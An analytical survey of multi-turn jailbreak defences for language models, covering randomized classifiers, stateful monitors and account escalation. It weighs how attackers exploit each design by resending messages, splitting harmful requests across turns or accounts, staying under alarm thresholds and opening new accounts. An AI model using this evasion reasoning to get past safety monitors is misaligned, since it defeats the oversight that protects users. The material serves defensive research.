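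The measured gain disappeared when Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) used a better attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They point out that the original test attacked the average of the classifiers, which can produce a compromise change that fools none of them, even when the attacker could fool each one separately. Their attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. Against this attack, the mixtures did worse than a single classifier on all five network designs they compared. Pinot and colleagues' theorem still holds, since they proved only that a better mixture exists, not that their training method finds it.

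*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) shows that mixing classifiers can help only if the attacker can fool several of them individually but not all with the same change to the input. The matching penny gap is the difference between the share of classifiers the attacker can fool individually and the largest share that a single change can fool. A mixture's error rate under attack equals the average of its members' error rates under attack minus the average gap. In one of the paper's examples, no single classifier of the permitted type has an error rate below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two achieves 1/4.

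They also prove that when there are only two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given random one. Suppose a random classifier flags each message with some probability. For any fixed threshold, there is a deterministic classifier that always flags the messages whose probability exceeds it. Whatever the threshold, an attacker hiding a harmful message does best with the version that the random classifier is least likely to flag, so knowing the threshold doesn't help him. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers do as well as the random one, so at least one of them does at least as well.

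Randomizing can still help a defender that can't run every classifier. This result applies to answering or refusing, which is a choice between two labels, but it replaces a mixture with a deterministic weighted vote, which has to run every classifier. In the two-route game, the defender can run only one check, so choosing it at random helps. A defender that could run both would stop both attacks.

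With more than two labels, randomness can help even without such limits. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct cases where it significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. A refusal policy that can also redirect the user or hand the request to a weaker model has more than two outcomes, so the two-label theorem doesn't settle whether it should randomize.

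### Repeating an attack on a random defence

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) measure the average error on a single attempt and deliberately leave out repeated attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who keeps submitting the same image. If a defence redraws its randomness for each submission and labels the image correctly with probability p each time, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability only pᴺ. A defence that draws its randomness once and reuses it gives the same answer every time. Averaged over images, the two defences are equally accurate on the first try, but from the second try on, the one that redraws is less likely to have labelled every submission correctly.

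They tested this on a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Under repeated submissions, the defence was less reliable with fresh noise than with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a more general way to fix the randomness. If the defender draws enough random settings in advance and takes a majority vote over them, the error rate under attack is, with high probability, close to that of the original random classifier.

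Lucas and colleagues report one contrary result. They tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up. When they fixed the noise, the defence's accuracy against an attack that searches for a weak point fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and cycling through three restored it fully. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, but changing the noise still made a real difference against this attack. An attack designed for the cycle might do better.

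Robey and colleagues proposed a similar defence for language models, SmoothLLM, in 2023. It randomly alters characters in several copies of a message and compares the model's replies. The retry formula applies if the defence draws new alterations for each request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds on 30% of altered copies and the defence takes a majority vote over 11 copies. The attack then wins the vote only 8% of the time, but an attacker who sends the same message 20 times has about an 80% chance of winning at least once. If the defence always altered the same message in the same way, resending it would not help the attacker.

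*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) tests SmoothLLM and two other defences on five models against an automated multi-turn attack. The researchers adapted SmoothLLM to alter only the latest user message before each reply. They conclude that current defences are insufficient against such attacks. The test didn't include a version of SmoothLLM with fixed alterations, so it can't show whether the randomness helped or hurt. Altering each message separately also does little against a mosaic attack, because every message is harmless enough to answer.

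A defence that changes from time to time falls between a fresh draw for each request and a single permanent draw. Each change makes some of what the attacker has learned useless, but it also gives his failed messages another chance. In the two-route game, if the defender redraws its check every day with an 80% chance of checking route 1, an attacker with one account who attacks on a single day can expect to gain at most 1.6. If he can wait, he tries only route 1, once a day, and his expected gain after ten days is 3.57, the same as against a fresh draw for each request. Changes that permanently repair a weakness don't have this drawback, because they lower p for every later attempt.

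## When does memory of past turns help?

In a mosaic attack, a defender needs the earlier turns to see what the answers reveal together. How much remembering them helps depends on what the defender keeps and on whether attackers' conversations differ from those of honest users.

### One request in two conversations

Suppose a user asks a chat model for an email telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed. In one conversation, the user runs a small business and has just asked how to move its account to another bank. In the other, the user has asked who approves payments at a certain company and which suppliers it pays. The email is routine in the first conversation and completes an invoice fraud in the second, though an honest person could have sent any of these messages.

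A stateless defender sees only the request for the email, so it has to treat both users alike. To rule out helping the fraudster, it must refuse the business owner too. La Malfa and colleagues call such a request an ambiguous fragment. They prove that wherever one exists, no stateless defender can both rule out failure and give the honest user any help. If every honest conversation depends on an answer to an ambiguous fragment, a stateless defender that never fails helps no honest users. A more accurate classifier wouldn't change this, because the message alone doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two users apart.

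Memory solves the example because the two conversations have different earlier turns. It wouldn't help against a fraudster who copied the business owner's conversation word for word.

### Why a longer window isn't enough

Checking the latest message together with a few before it is a form of memory that takes little compute, but La Malfa and colleagues prove that no fixed number of recent messages is enough in general. Their proof compares two conversations of N turns that differ only in the first message. Answering the last message is useful after the honest opening and harmful after the malicious one. A defender that sees only the last h messages, with h smaller than N, sees the same messages at the end of both conversations, so it must answer with the same probability in both, and the argument about the email applies again.

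The window in this proof contains only the user's messages. If it also contained the defender's replies, the defender could store information in them, for instance by restating in every reply what the user had asked for so far. It would then remember the whole conversation despite its short window.

A defender that reads the full history of a session avoids the problem. The theorem matters for monitors that read only an extract and for conversations too long for a model to process at once.

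### The watchman

La Malfa and colleagues propose a running summary, which they call a watchman. With each new message, the defender updates the summary from the old summary, its own last reply and the new message. It then chooses its reply based only on the updated summary and the new message. A summary that never changes makes the defender stateless, while one that records everything gives it full memory. In the email example, the summary might only need to record that the user has asked about another company's payments.

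The summary must contain enough information to determine whether answering now could lead to harm even if the defender refused every later message. The defender refuses if answering could lead to such harm (a risky point) and answers otherwise (a safe point). La Malfa and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, this policy never fails against any attacker and gives some help to every honest user who reaches a point where they need an answer.

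| Condition | What it means in the email example |
|---|---|
| The summary never treats a risky point and a safe one as the same | It keeps the fraudster's conversation apart from the business owner's |
| Every point where an honest user needs an answer is safe | No honest user needs the email after asking the fraudster's questions |
| A conversation in which the defender refuses everything is never harmful | Refusals alone give the fraudster nothing he can use |
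| Honest users with the same summary and the same request can all use the same answer | One draft suits every business owner who changes banks |

The policy never fails. The defender answers a message only if that point is safe, so no harm can follow if it refuses everything afterwards. It does refuse everything after the last message it answers, so no harm follows. If it never answers anything, the third condition rules out harm.

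The second condition is the hardest to meet. For example, an accountant might have good reason to ask who approves payments at a client and then need the email, but the watchman would refuse her. The theorem's guarantee of "some help" is also weak, because it means only that an honest user's expected benefit is above zero.

An experiment in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) supports tracking relevant evidence instead of just reading more history. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task step by step with software tools, spread a hidden side task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were merely shown more history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

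### What an exact summary costs

Suppose a harmful whole consists of m parts, which can arrive in any order. La Malfa and colleagues prove that an exact watchman may then need 2ᵐ states, one for each set of parts that could have appeared so far. If the watchman gave two different sets the same state, the same later messages could complete the whole in one conversation but not in the other. The watchman couldn't tell the conversations apart, so it would have to allow the harmful whole in one or refuse needlessly in the other.

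With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 possible states, but the defender can store its current state in just 20 bits, each recording whether one part has appeared.

Recognising a harmful combination can take much more work than remembering the parts. Suppose the defender has kept n pieces of information and can only ask an oracle (a perfect judge that gives no reasons) whether a selection of them becomes harmful when combined with the new message. If harmful selections follow no pattern, any selection the defender hasn't asked about could be the harmful one. The defender therefore needs 2ⁿ questions in the worst case, which is over a million for 20 pieces and over a trillion for 40. A method that chooses its questions at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least a third as many on average.

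If adding pieces never makes a harmful selection harmless, the defender needs only one question, which covers all the pieces at once. This assumption is reasonable for information, since an attacker can ignore whatever he doesn't need. But the judge must also be able to find five relevant pieces among hundreds of irrelevant ones, which the oracle does by definition and a real classifier may not.

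Learning which parts are dangerous can be easy too, at least for typical conversations. If there are n known topics and some unknown set of them is harmful in combination, La Malfa and colleagues show that

(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

labelled examples are enough to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 topics, about 1,850 examples give 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. That accuracy applies to conversations like those in the examples, and an attacker can seek out the remaining 1%.

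A watchman that makes mistakes has more chances to fail in a longer conversation. Let δ be the miss rate, the highest probability that the defender mistakes any risky point for a safe one. The defender fails only if it makes this mistake in at least one of N turns, so its chance of failure is at most Nδ. With a miss rate of 0.1%, this limit is 1% for ten turns and 5% for fifty. The limit on the share of help lost to needless refusals doesn't grow with length if the benefits of separate answers simply add up. In that case, a defender that wrongly refuses at most 5% of the time at any point where an honest user needs an answer still provides at least 95% of the exact watchman's help. Longer conversations therefore give the defender a reason to accept more needless refusals in return for fewer misses.

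A developer can't put a benchmark miss rate into this formula, though, because the formula uses the miss rate at the worst point an attacker could reach. For a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, that rate is either 0 or 1, so one missed conversation makes the limit meaningless.

Some designs also have a weakness that memory can't remove. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers defences that rewrite messages, leave safe ones unchanged, and never change their output abruptly when a message changes slightly. It proves that at every turn, some message exactly on the border between safe and unsafe passes through unchanged, even if the defence uses the full history. The result is narrow, because a message on the border may be harmless and the theorem doesn't apply to defences that block messages outright, since blocking changes the output abruptly.

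### Adding up weak evidence

The exact watchman classifies every point as safe or risky, but a real monitor can usually only estimate how suspicious a point is. Memory then helps by letting the monitor combine pieces of evidence that are each too weak on their own.

Let p be the probability that the user is malicious. The odds of malice are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, each new message multiplies these odds by the probability that an attacker would send it at this point, divided by the probability that an honest user would. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

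new log-odds = old log-odds + log(P(message | attacker, history) / P(message | honest user, history)).

If 0.05% of users are malicious, the log-odds that a given user is malicious start at −7.60. The refusal threshold from the earlier example, just under 0.1%, corresponds to −6.91, so the defender should refuse once the evidence adds up to 0.69. A message that attackers are 15% more likely to send than other users adds 0.14. Five such messages add 0.70, which crosses the threshold. A stateless defender starts again at −7.60 before every message and would answer all five.

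A plain sum has a drawback if a user's behavior can change. Thirty harmless turns may push the total so far down that a later attack takes many turns to bring it back up. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to jailbreaks. At each turn t, their detector produces a risk score r between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model is likely to comply with a harmful request. They convert the score to log-odds, Λ = log(r/(1 − r)), and update the total G:

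Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from G₀ = 0.

Here κ is the average of Λ in harmless conversations, so each turn contributes only its excess over that average. The alarm goes off when G reaches a set level A. Because the scores come from a trained detector and not from exact probabilities, G measures suspicion but isn't the log-odds of malice.

Suppose the alarm level is 5. A steady excess of 1 per turn triggers the alarm in 5 turns, and an excess of 0.2 triggers it in 25. If the excess is zero or negative, the total stays at zero and the alarm never goes off. If honest turns typically score 10%, an excess of 1 corresponds to a score of about 23% and an excess of 0.2 to a score of about 12%.

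Memory thus makes a quick attack harder, because to finish in n turns without an alarm, the attacker has to keep his average excess below 5/n. A slow attack can still succeed unless the defender also limits the length of sessions. Memory doesn't help against an attacker whose messages look no more suspicious than an honest user's. The total also resets to zero in a new session unless the defender stores it.

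Real scores fluctuate, so even honest users eventually set off the alarm. The next table gives the approximate average number of turns before an alarm if the alarm level stays at 5 and each turn's excess is independent and normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score compared with an honest user's | κ at the honest average | κ raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
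| Same (honest user) | 38 | 930 |
| 0.2 higher (slow attacker) | 19 | 200 |
| 1 higher (fast attacker) | 6 | 10 |

With κ at the honest average, an honest user triggers a false alarm about every 38 turns. Raising κ makes false alarms rare, and the defender still catches the fast attacker in about 10 turns but takes about 200 to catch the slow one.

Other ways of combining scores change how much excess an attacker can add per turn without triggering the alarm. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one defence whose score gives older turns less weight and another that blocks at the first turn where the reply would enable harm. If a total keeps 90% of its value from one turn to the next, a steady excess of 0.2 per turn can never raise it above 2. With an alarm level of 5, an attacker who stays below 0.5 per turn never triggers the alarm. Averaging is even worse, because a steady excess of 0.2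 still averages 0.2 however many turns the attacker takes. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that rejects averaging the risk of separate turns for this purpose.

Accumulating scores also can't help if the detector scores harmful and harmless actions the same. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested CUSUM on prompt injections split into mild instructions and spread over an AI agent's work, with each instruction below the detector's alarm threshold. In tasks with code repositories, the instructions raised the total in all four attacks, by between 0.01 and 0.14, but two of the six harmless comparison cases rose by more than three of those attacks did, so the separation was only partial. In a wider set of tasks, the total didn't rise in any of the three attacks, because the detector gave harmful and harmless actions nearly the same score. These samples are tiny, but the second result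 follows from the arithmetic, since the total can't rise if each step adds nothing to it.

### How early SafeDream raised the alarm

Yan and colleagues tested their system on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took attack conversations from three existing collections, the largest containing about 30,000. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation of similar length on the same topic, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous topics. Three classifiers checked every reply from the model, and the attack counted as successful at the first reply that at least two of them labelled harmful. The "detection lead" is the number of turns from the alarm to that reply, and it is negative if the alarm comes after it.

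The table compares SafeDream with the earliest of five stateless classifiers, SelfDefend, and the earliest of three methods that retrain the model itself, TARS. Each cell gives the average lead in turns and the share of harmless conversations that caused a false alarm.

| Collection | SafeDream | TARS | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11, 7.9% | 0.38, 5.9% | −0.07, 22.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20, 6.6% | 0.55, 5.7% | −0.18, 11.5% |
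| SafeMTData | 1.06, 8.0% | 0.31, 4.2% | −0.35, 23.8% |

SafeDream raised the alarm about one turn early, while all five stateless classifiers were late on average. It also caught more attacks than TARS on every collection (88.7% against 85.4% on XGuard-Train), but TARS had fewer false alarms.

The early alarms came mainly from a second component rather than from CUSUM. This component runs when the total is high but still below the alarm level. A small model simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages like those in known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the total rises much more in the simulated attacks, the system raises the alarm at once. When Yan and colleagues removed this component, the lead on XGuard-Train fell to 0.53 turns and the share of attacks caught fell to 75.4%. Removing CUSUM instead increased the lead to 1.49 turns, but false alarms rose from 7.9%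 to 13.8%.

A further test gives the clearest evidence that the sequence of turns carries information. Yan and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation, which would happen half the time by guessing. The full system scored 91%, but only 63% when they shuffled the turns. A version that processed each turn independently scored 52%. That last result also makes it unlikely that the system simply recognised GPT-4o's writing style, which would have shown up in single turns too.

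Whether SafeDream's alarms come before any harm depends on the definition of a successful attack. If an attack succeeds as soon as any one of the three classifiers labels a reply harmful, the alarm comes 1.53 turns late on average, which is still earlier than with the other methods for which Yan and colleagues report this figure. Some partly harmful replies may therefore reach the attacker before the alarm.

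The false alarms would also be a serious problem in everyday use. If 50 in 100,000 sessions were malicious and the XGuard-Train rates held, SafeDream would catch about 44 attackers and interrupt about 7,900 honest users. Fewer honest users would probably be interrupted in practice, because most honest conversations aren't about dangerous topics. The test attacks came from existing collections, so no attacker could adapt to SafeDream. The system also needs new training for each model, and because it reads the model's internal activity, a company that can only send messages to someone else's model can't use it.

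### Memory across sessions and accounts

A defender who wants to use records from several sessions or accounts has to decide which ones belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. A standard monitor first scores each request by itself. The system then groups requests with similar content from all users and keeps the most suspicious ones in each group. If a request scores high, or if enough suspicious requests collect in its group, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse. This slower step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

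Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that an AI system had split among several accounts. They mixed the attacks into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests. This criterion is generous because the attacker may already have received answers to other requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | With memory across accounts | Standard monitor |
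|---|---|---|
| 10 | Catches 81–87% of attacks, refuses in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations | Catches 75%, refuses in 2.7% |
| 100, strict limit on false alarms | Catches 66%, refuses in 1.5% | Catches 55%, refuses in 1.5% |
| 100, looser limit | Catches 85%, refuses in 4.3% | Needs to refuse in 9.0% to catch as many |

The gain is clear but limited, and Brown and colleagues found that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. If 0.05% of conversations were malicious, there would be about 2,000 harmless ones for each attack, twenty times as many as in the harder test. A false alarm rate of 1.5% would interrupt 15,000 conversations in every million. According to the instructions for the system's language model, its strict policy can block legitimate defensive security work.

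Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked it more than 100,000 times over two months. They found that an early version kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries. The monitor could also catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt in different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off, so here the records of other sessions helped in a way that a longer conversation didn't.

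Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this kind of monitoring stopped standard iterative attacks, which keep revising a request until it gets through. It did not stop attackers who adapted to it.

Memory across accounts also raises a privacy problem that memory within a session doesn't. The monitor stores parts of users' conversations and compares them with strangers' requests, so what one person wrote can contribute to a refusal for someone else, normally without either of them knowing. A defender could store less, like the watchman who keeps only a few bits, but Brown and colleagues' language model needs the actual text to judge whether requests from different accounts form one attack. Stronger identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition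 Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such checks reduce access and privacy.

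## When does it help to become stricter after each suspicious request?

A defender that remembers suspicious requests can use them to judge the next message, or it can escalate, which means treating the user more strictly from then on. Escalation can stop an attacker even if the classifier gets no better at judging messages, because it limits how often the attacker can try. But honest users also trigger classifiers, so escalation can restrict them too.

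### From stricter filters to closed accounts

The mildest form of escalation is a lower threshold for refusing. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it reverses this after a period with few or no violations. In June 2026, OpenAI described a similar step for two of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI could run an extra check on all of an account's requests, on any subject, if the account had recently sent many that looked risky for cybersecurity or biology. Further risky requests extended the checks. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer described this rule, so the company may have dropped it.

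A defender can also move the user to a more limited model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex did this in April 2026. Codex sent a suspicious request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and after repeated flags it could send all of an account's requests there. The user could wait for the restriction to end or apply to Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for security work. Vaughan also cites dozens of reports of false alarms from developers.

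Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes an apparently stricter response, in which models can end a conversation as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It does little to limit an attacker, who can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

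The last step is to close the account. OpenAI uses warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and may close an account if violations continue after a warning. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists past violations, severity and legal requirements among the factors that determine the penalty. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). Users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half, and the company overturned 1,700 bans. The number of overturned bans is a poor measure of how many were mistaken, since people who lose an account may not appeal. Many of the bans may also be unrelated to jailbreaks, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other grounds, such as opening an account from an unsupported location.

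### Blocking after a fixed number of flags

An invented example shows what escalation can achieve. Each harmful attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If it fails, the classifier flags it and the model refuses. The defender blocks the user at the Tth flag, so the attacker has at most T attempts. By the retry formula, his chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵀ.

For T = 3, the attacker has a 27% chance of success. Without a limit, he would have an 88% chance within 20 attempts and would almost certainly succeed eventually.

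If an honest user sends 20 messages, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, the defender blocks this user with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, at T = 1. At T = 3, the probability falls to 0.1%, because the user is blocked only after three flags and has an 81.8% chance of collecting none, a 16.5% chance of one and a 1.6% chance of two. The table also shows results for a worse classifier.

| Flags before a block (T) | Attacker succeeds | Honest user blocked, 1% false flags | Honest user blocked, 10% false flags |
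|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 88% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 5 | 41% | under 0.001% | 4% |

With the better classifier, waiting for the third flag (T = 3) nearly triples the attacker's chance of success but makes blocks of honest users about 180 times rarer. This is because an honest user must be wrongly flagged three times before being blocked, while the attacker is flagged on nine attempts out of ten. With the worse classifier, T = 3 still blocks a third of honest sessions.

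The 0.1% figure also holds only if false flags fall evenly on all honest users. Suppose a tenth of these users, perhaps security workers, get false flags on 10% of their messages and the rest get none. The average is still 1%, but T = 3 blocks 32% of that group's sessions, or 3.2% of all honest sessions. A company that knew only the average would underestimate the number of blocks by a factor of about 32.

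Flags also have to expire, because an honest user who sends 20 messages a day with a 1% false-flag rate has a 94% chance of collecting at least three flags in a month. If the defender resets the count every day, this user is fairly safe, but a patient attacker can make two attempts a day without ever reaching the third flag, so the block only delays him. After ten days he has made 20 attempts and has an 88% chance of having succeeded.

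### What the Gandalf data show

Pfister and colleagues studied session blocking with data from a randomized trial in Gandalf, their password game. In October and November 2024, the trial collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions, each of which was one player's attempt at one level. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One searched for forbidden strings such as "password", one called the model a second time to check for attacks, and one gave the model longer instructions about what not to reveal. The last level combined all three.

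The trial randomized these defences, but no player faced session blocking, so Pfister and colleagues worked out afterwards what it would have done. They selected sessions in which the player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the three defences blocked, leaving out the summarising task, where refusals were hard to identify. They ran every prompt from these sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With all three defences combined, blocking the session at the third flag would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

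The rule works so well here because players usually needed many tries to win. In the general chatbot, players who got past the longer instructions needed an average of 28 to 35 prompts, depending on the model. Most winners in the selected sessions would have collected three flags before they found the prompt that worked.

The harm to honest users was harder to measure, because everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker. Pfister and colleagues had only single prompts from honest users, some ordinary and some borderline (written to resemble attacks). They simulated longer sessions by drawing false flags independently at the measured rates, with session lengths matching the attackers'. The table gives their rates for the combined defence, along with results from the same method for a session of exactly 20 turns with T = 3.

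| Model | Ordinary prompts flagged | Ordinary session blocked | Borderline prompts flagged | Borderline session blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 38% | 42.0% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 26.3% | 93% |

The loss of usefulness looks acceptable for ordinary conversations on the two better models, but the rule makes a long session almost impossible for someone whose work consists of borderline requests. A higher threshold T would help these users but let more attackers through. Pfister and colleagues found that a threshold of two flags gave the best balance of security and usefulness when they tested on borderline prompts and gave usefulness a weight of 0.4.

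The 75% figure is probably too high for attackers who know the rule. The recorded players lost nothing by drawing a flag, so they had no reason to avoid one. Someone who knows that the third flag ends the session can choose less suspicious messages, or stop after two flags and start again. The task also favours the defence, because almost any serious attempt to extract a password looks like an attack. The harmless-looking parts of a mosaic attack may draw no flags, in which case no value of T stops it. In practice, a user's false flags are also unlikely to be independent. A nurse flagged for asking about overdoses will probably ask about them again.

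### Stricter for everyone, or only after a flag

A defender could be strict from the start instead of escalating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier's lenient setting lets through 10% of attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, while its strict setting lets through 2% and wrongly refuses 5%. The defender can use either setting throughout, or start with the lenient one and switch to the strict one after the first flag. The attacker has 20 attempts and is flagged whenever one fails, and the honest user sends 20 messages.

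| Policy | Attacker succeeds, one account | Attacker succeeds, new account after each flag | Average wrong refusals per honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 88% | 88% | 0.20 |
| Always strict | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Strict after the first flag | 39% | 88% | 0.27 |

Against an attacker with one account, escalation provides most of the security of the strict setting with about a quarter of the burden on honest users. Most honest users stay in the lenient setting, while nine in ten attackers are moved out of it after one attempt. If the attacker can open a new account after each flag, escalation gives no protection, and the strict setting is the only one of the three options that does.

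Escalation also can't reduce the attacker's chance on his first attempt, which stays at 10%. That may already be too high for requests that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, so a company has reason to use the strict setting for them from the first message. Escalation suits subjects where one success does limited harm and attackers usually need several tries.

### The price of a new account

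The cost of replacing a blocked account can be built into the first example. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and s = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ the chance that an account yields a success before the defender blocks it. Let E be the expected number of accounts an attacker uses to get one success. He always uses one, and with probability 1 − s it fails and he is back where he began, so

E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s.

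With p = 0.1 and T = 3, the attacker needs 3.7 accounts on average to succeed. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

If an account costs k and an attempt costs a, the expected cost of one success is

k/s + a/p.

The second term doesn't contain T. The attacker needs ten attempts on average however often the defender blocks him, because a block interrupts him without making his next attempt any less likely to work. The rule therefore raises only the first term. Blocking at the third flag adds about $3.70 to the cost of a success if an account costs $1, and about $740 if it costs $200. If the attacker only needs to start a new session after a block, k is close to zero and the rule adds almost nothing.

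By the formula, a harsher rule gains little compared with more expensive accounts. Blocking at the first flag raises the first term from 3.7k to 10k, but in the example it also blocks 18% of honest users. Making accounts 2.7 times as expensive has the same effect on the attacker without any extra blocks, though honest users then have to pay or prove more to sign up.

OpenAI tries to link a banned user's accounts, and its description of community safety says that it may ban the person's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. This doesn't always work. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, disclosed that the person behind the violence in Tumbler Ridge had a second account. OpenAI had closed the first in June 2025 for violating its policies. It had a system for finding people who return after a ban, but it discovered the second account only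 after the person's name became public.

Verified identities are harder to replace. OpenAI requires verification and account-security measures for Daybreak, the current form of its Trusted Access programme. Someone who loses verified access can't get it back with a new email address, so the threat of losing it is a meaningful deterrent.

A company that can't tell users apart can also punish the wrong people. Many firms build products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may not know which of a firm's customers sent a request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if the firm doesn't attach a separate identifier to each user, the whole firm can temporarily lose access to the most cyber-capable models because of suspicious activity. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

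The defender can also make attempts, rather than accounts, more expensive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges for these early blocks only when the classifier concerns biology, the development of frontier language models, or distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic says its false-alarm rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. A charge of c per refusal adds c(1/p − 1), or 9c in the example, to the expected cost of a success. The attacker can't avoid the charge by opening new accounts, because it applies on every account.

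### How regulators treat repeat offenders

Economists have studied escalation in pollution control. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty when it does is small compared with the cost of obeying the rules. Yet firms comply much of the time. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In his model, as Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain, the agency adjusts both the frequency of inspections and the expected penalty to a firm's record. A firm then has a reason to comply beyond the current period's penalty, because its record affects how the agency treats it later.

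In a simplified version with invented numbers, each factory gains 1 a month by ignoring a rule, and the law caps the fine at 0.8. Even if the agency inspected every factory every month, each would still gain 0.2 by breaking the rule, so no uniform policy would lead any of them to comply.

Suppose the agency instead keeps two lists. It inspects factories on the ordinary list with 25% probability each month. If it catches a violator there, it moves the factory to a watch list for the next month without fining it. On the watch list it inspects every month, fines violators 0.8, and returns a factory to the ordinary list after one clean month. A factory that always breaks the rule ends up on the watch list permanently and gains 0.2 a month. If it complies only while on the watch list, it gains 1 in four months out of five on average, or 0.8 a month. A patient factory therefore complies a fifth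 of the time, and the agency never collects a fine. By requiring more clean months, the agency could raise compliance to almost four fifths. If it required even more, the factory would do better to keep violating on the watch list and pay the fines.

Anthropic's temporary filters for repeat violators resemble the watch list, since good behavior gets a user off them. But a user can change identity more easily than a factory can. If a factory could buy a new identity for k each time it landed on the watch list, it could break the rule every month and pay k once every four months on average. Its monthly gain would be 1 − k/4. If k were below 0.8, this gain would exceed 0.8 and the watch list would produce no compliance. Harrington's mechanism also depends on violators wanting to keep coming back, so it does little to deter someone who wants one answer and will then leave.

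*Regulatory dealing* explains the same puzzle differently. An agency may tolerate some of a firm's violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, for instance at another of the firm's plants. A chat company can hardly make such a deal with anonymous users.

Legal scholars and economists also debate whether repeat offenders should face higher penalties. Dana (2001) cites data showing that organisations in the United States receive higher criminal sanctions for repeat offences, and describes calls to raise environmental penalties for firms with past violations. The basic theory of deterrence, part of the field surveyed in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), gives no obvious reason for this. In that theory, a penalty deters an offence if its size times the chance of detection exceeds the offender's gain. If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection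 is 10%, a penalty above 100 is enough for first and repeat offences alike. If the authorities watch past offenders more closely and detect 20% of their offences, a penalty above 50 is enough for them, so by this reasoning penalties should fall with each offence.

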